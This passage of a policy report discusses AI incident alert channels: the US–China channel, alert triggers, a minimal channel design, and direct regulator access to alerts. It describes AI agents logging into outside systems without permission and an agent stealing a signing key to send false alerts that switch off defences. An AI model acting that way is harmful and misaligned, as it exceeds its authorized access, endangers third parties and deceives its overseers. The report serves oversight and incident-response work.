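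Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to the channel at their summit later that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The channel is for "SI incidents" in the US version and "AI incidents" in the Chinese version. The different names matter only if the two sides mean different technologies, but neither announcement defines an incident. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date and that it was unclear what information the two sides would share.

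Little had changed by mid-November. On 10 November, Bessent again said the two sides had agreed to establish the channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more contact and coordination to prevent AI security risks, according to 24 Chasa's *Доналд Тръмп*.

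Experts disagree about what would trigger an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If the Medicare portal had been Chinese, the incident would have required a notice under Triolo's trigger but probably not under Chan's.

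Triolo's trigger is better for a live alert because a developer can see within minutes that its agent has logged in to someone else's machine, while the amount of harm done is often the last thing investigators learn. But agents that probe websites all day could produce far more notices than two rival governments want to exchange.

Public health has a possible compromise. Under the International Health Regulations, a country answers four yes-or-no questions about an outbreak, and two yeses oblige it to notify the World Health Organization (WHO). An AI version might ask:

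1. Has an agent entered a system that doesn't belong to its developer?
2. Is it still active, or has nobody confirmed that it has stopped?
3. Does the system serve a hospital, a power grid, a bank or the armed forces?
4. Could the other government mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack?

An agent that looks around an abandoned blog and then stops would get one yes answer, while an agent in a Chinese hospital's network would get at least two, even if it had done no damage yet.

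The governments also have to hear about incidents before they can pass them on. Triolo notes that both would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information. They found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, with particular gaps in cross-border information exchange and joint exercises. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that support from the two leaders "produces a channel rather than a process" if there are no agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds.

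A political dispute could also close the channel when it is most needed. China and the United States have held regular meetings on avoiding military accidents at sea under an agreement signed in 1998. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that these stopped in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024. Cancelling a meeting is a more visible protest than refusing to answer a telephone, so an alert line might survive a dispute that interrupts other talks. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. Technical staff would build that habit by exchanging a test message every week, at no political risk to their leaders.

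### A minimal channel

An alert channel between organizations needs at least six parts. Older schemes in other fields have each of them, at least on paper.

| Part | Minimum for AI incidents | Scheme that has it |
|---|---|---|
| Named contacts | Two people or duty desks per organization, with telephone numbers that somebody checks every month | security.txt, a standard file in which a website lists its security contact and the date the information expires |
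| Keys exchanged in advance | Each side has the other's public key before any incident | The Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963, for which each government delivered coding tapes through its embassy |
| Agreed severity levels | Three levels, each tied to what the recipient should do | The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, with levels from 0 to 7 |
| Acknowledgement | A named person takes charge within 15 minutes, or the sender tries the next contact | The International Health Regulations, which require countries to answer or acknowledge the WHO's requests to verify an outbreak within 24 hours |
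| Regular tests | A test message every week and an unannounced exercise twice a year | The Washington–Moscow hotline, which operators test every hour |
| A recipient staffed at all hours | Someone awake who can disconnect a machine or reach a person who can | The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which requires contact points to be available continuously |

AI developers would have to adapt some of these. The nuclear scale, for example, mainly helps officials explain an event to the public after experts have assessed it. The levels of an AI channel have to be usable in the first few minutes, so they should depend on whether the recipient needs to act now, investigate today, or read the alert when convenient.

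Suppose the agent in run 212 logs in to a payroll company's server at 02:31. The exchange might go like this:

1. At 02:34 the engineer pauses the run and disconnects its host computer.
2. At 02:40 she sends the payroll company a signed alert marked "act now": "An AI agent from our company logged in to your server at 02:31 with the account 'backup'. We stopped the agent at 02:34. Please disable the account and keep your logs. We don't yet know the cause."
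3. By 02:55 nobody has taken charge, so her software calls the second contact.
4. At 03:02 the payroll company's duty officer answers. She calls the developer back on the number she already has on file, takes charge and disables the account.

In the alert, the developer states only facts it has observed and doesn't speculate about the cause or accept blame. Its lawyers can therefore approve the wording months before an incident, leaving the engineer to fill in the details. The duty officer who receives the alert calls the developer back to verify it, because an agent that has stolen the developer's signing key could send a convincing false alert, perhaps to make a company switch off its own defences. She can safely act before she has verified the sender if the requested step is easy to reverse, such as disabling one account.

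In this example, the two companies had exchanged contacts and keys beforehand, which doesn't scale well. For every pair among fifty organizations to do this takes 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 exchanges, and agents can enter any of millions of systems. If each organization registers with a central hub instead, fifty need only 50 exchanges. National cyber response teams could act as hubs, since many already pass warnings to companies in their countries. The hub adds a step and can fail, so developers should contact the victim directly where they can and use the hub when they have no contact or get no answer.

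Public statements about the US–China channel still leave open at least its severity levels and staffing. According to VOA, Triolo thinks both sides would probably need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes, and Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants both leaders to be told quickly about an incident that affects nuclear command systems.

### Alerts that outsiders see directly

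In the payroll example, the developer still decides whether to send the alert. A regulator or evaluator could instead receive the alerts automatically, at the same time as the developer's staff.

The main argument for direct access is that developers have misjudged alerts and have reasons to delay notices. When OpenAI's on-call staff decided on 27 June that a run need not stop, no outsider could challenge the decision. Outsiders also can't easily get the information another way. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about detecting out-of-control AI from public information, such as internet address records and conversations that users post online. They concluded that these methods are worth using but can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

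Much of the best evidence is in companies' private records. Bollinger and colleagues rated the feasibility of spotting an AI system's unexpected outside connections as low from public data but high with a regulator's access. These ratings are expert judgements rather than test results. They also note that the cloud companies that run AI models can see revealing traffic but aren't the ones watching for AI risks. They recommend formal arrangements for sharing such data with independent monitors.

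Confidentiality is a serious obstacle because an alert may contain stolen passwords, details of an unreleased model, or a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet. If OpenAI had sent ten organizations its alerts about the package server before JFrog could repair the flaw, an attacker would have had ten more places to learn about it. An outside body that collects every developer's alerts would be an attractive target for spies and AI agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, has called for a law requiring companies to publish what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. That would help researchers, but companies would first have to remove credentials and working attack methods, so publication can't replace a private warning.

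The recipient's capacity is another limit. Suppose ten developers each raise 48 alerts a day and pass all of them to one outside body. At 20 minutes an alert, reading them takes 160 hours a day, so seven people must be on duty at all times. Filling one seat around the clock takes about 4.2 full-time staff, so the body needs roughly 30 people. If one alert in 1,000 is real, they would see a real incident about every two days and know less about each run than the developer's own staff.

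Penalties for late reports could make over-reporting worse. If a developer can be fined for withholding an incident but not for reporting a harmless event, its lawyers will advise it to report everything. Staff at the outside body would then develop the same alarm fatigue as staff on a hospital ward.

Direct access is therefore worth its drawbacks for the narrow class of alerts showing that an agent has connected to a machine outside the company without permission. Someone else may already be in danger in these cases, and software can identify them without knowing why the agent made the connection. If each developer has two such alerts a week, the outside body gets about three a day. One person on duty can handle that, but the body needs four or five people to cover nights and weekends.

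For everything else, the outside body could receive only the number of alerts and a hash of each one, and ask for the contents when something looks odd. Near misses could go into a monthly report with names and passwords removed. Embedded evaluators could check a sample of the alerts that developers kept to themselves, because a developer that wants to avoid outside attention may classify connections as authorized after the event. The register of authorized tests would expose this if it records when each permission was granted.
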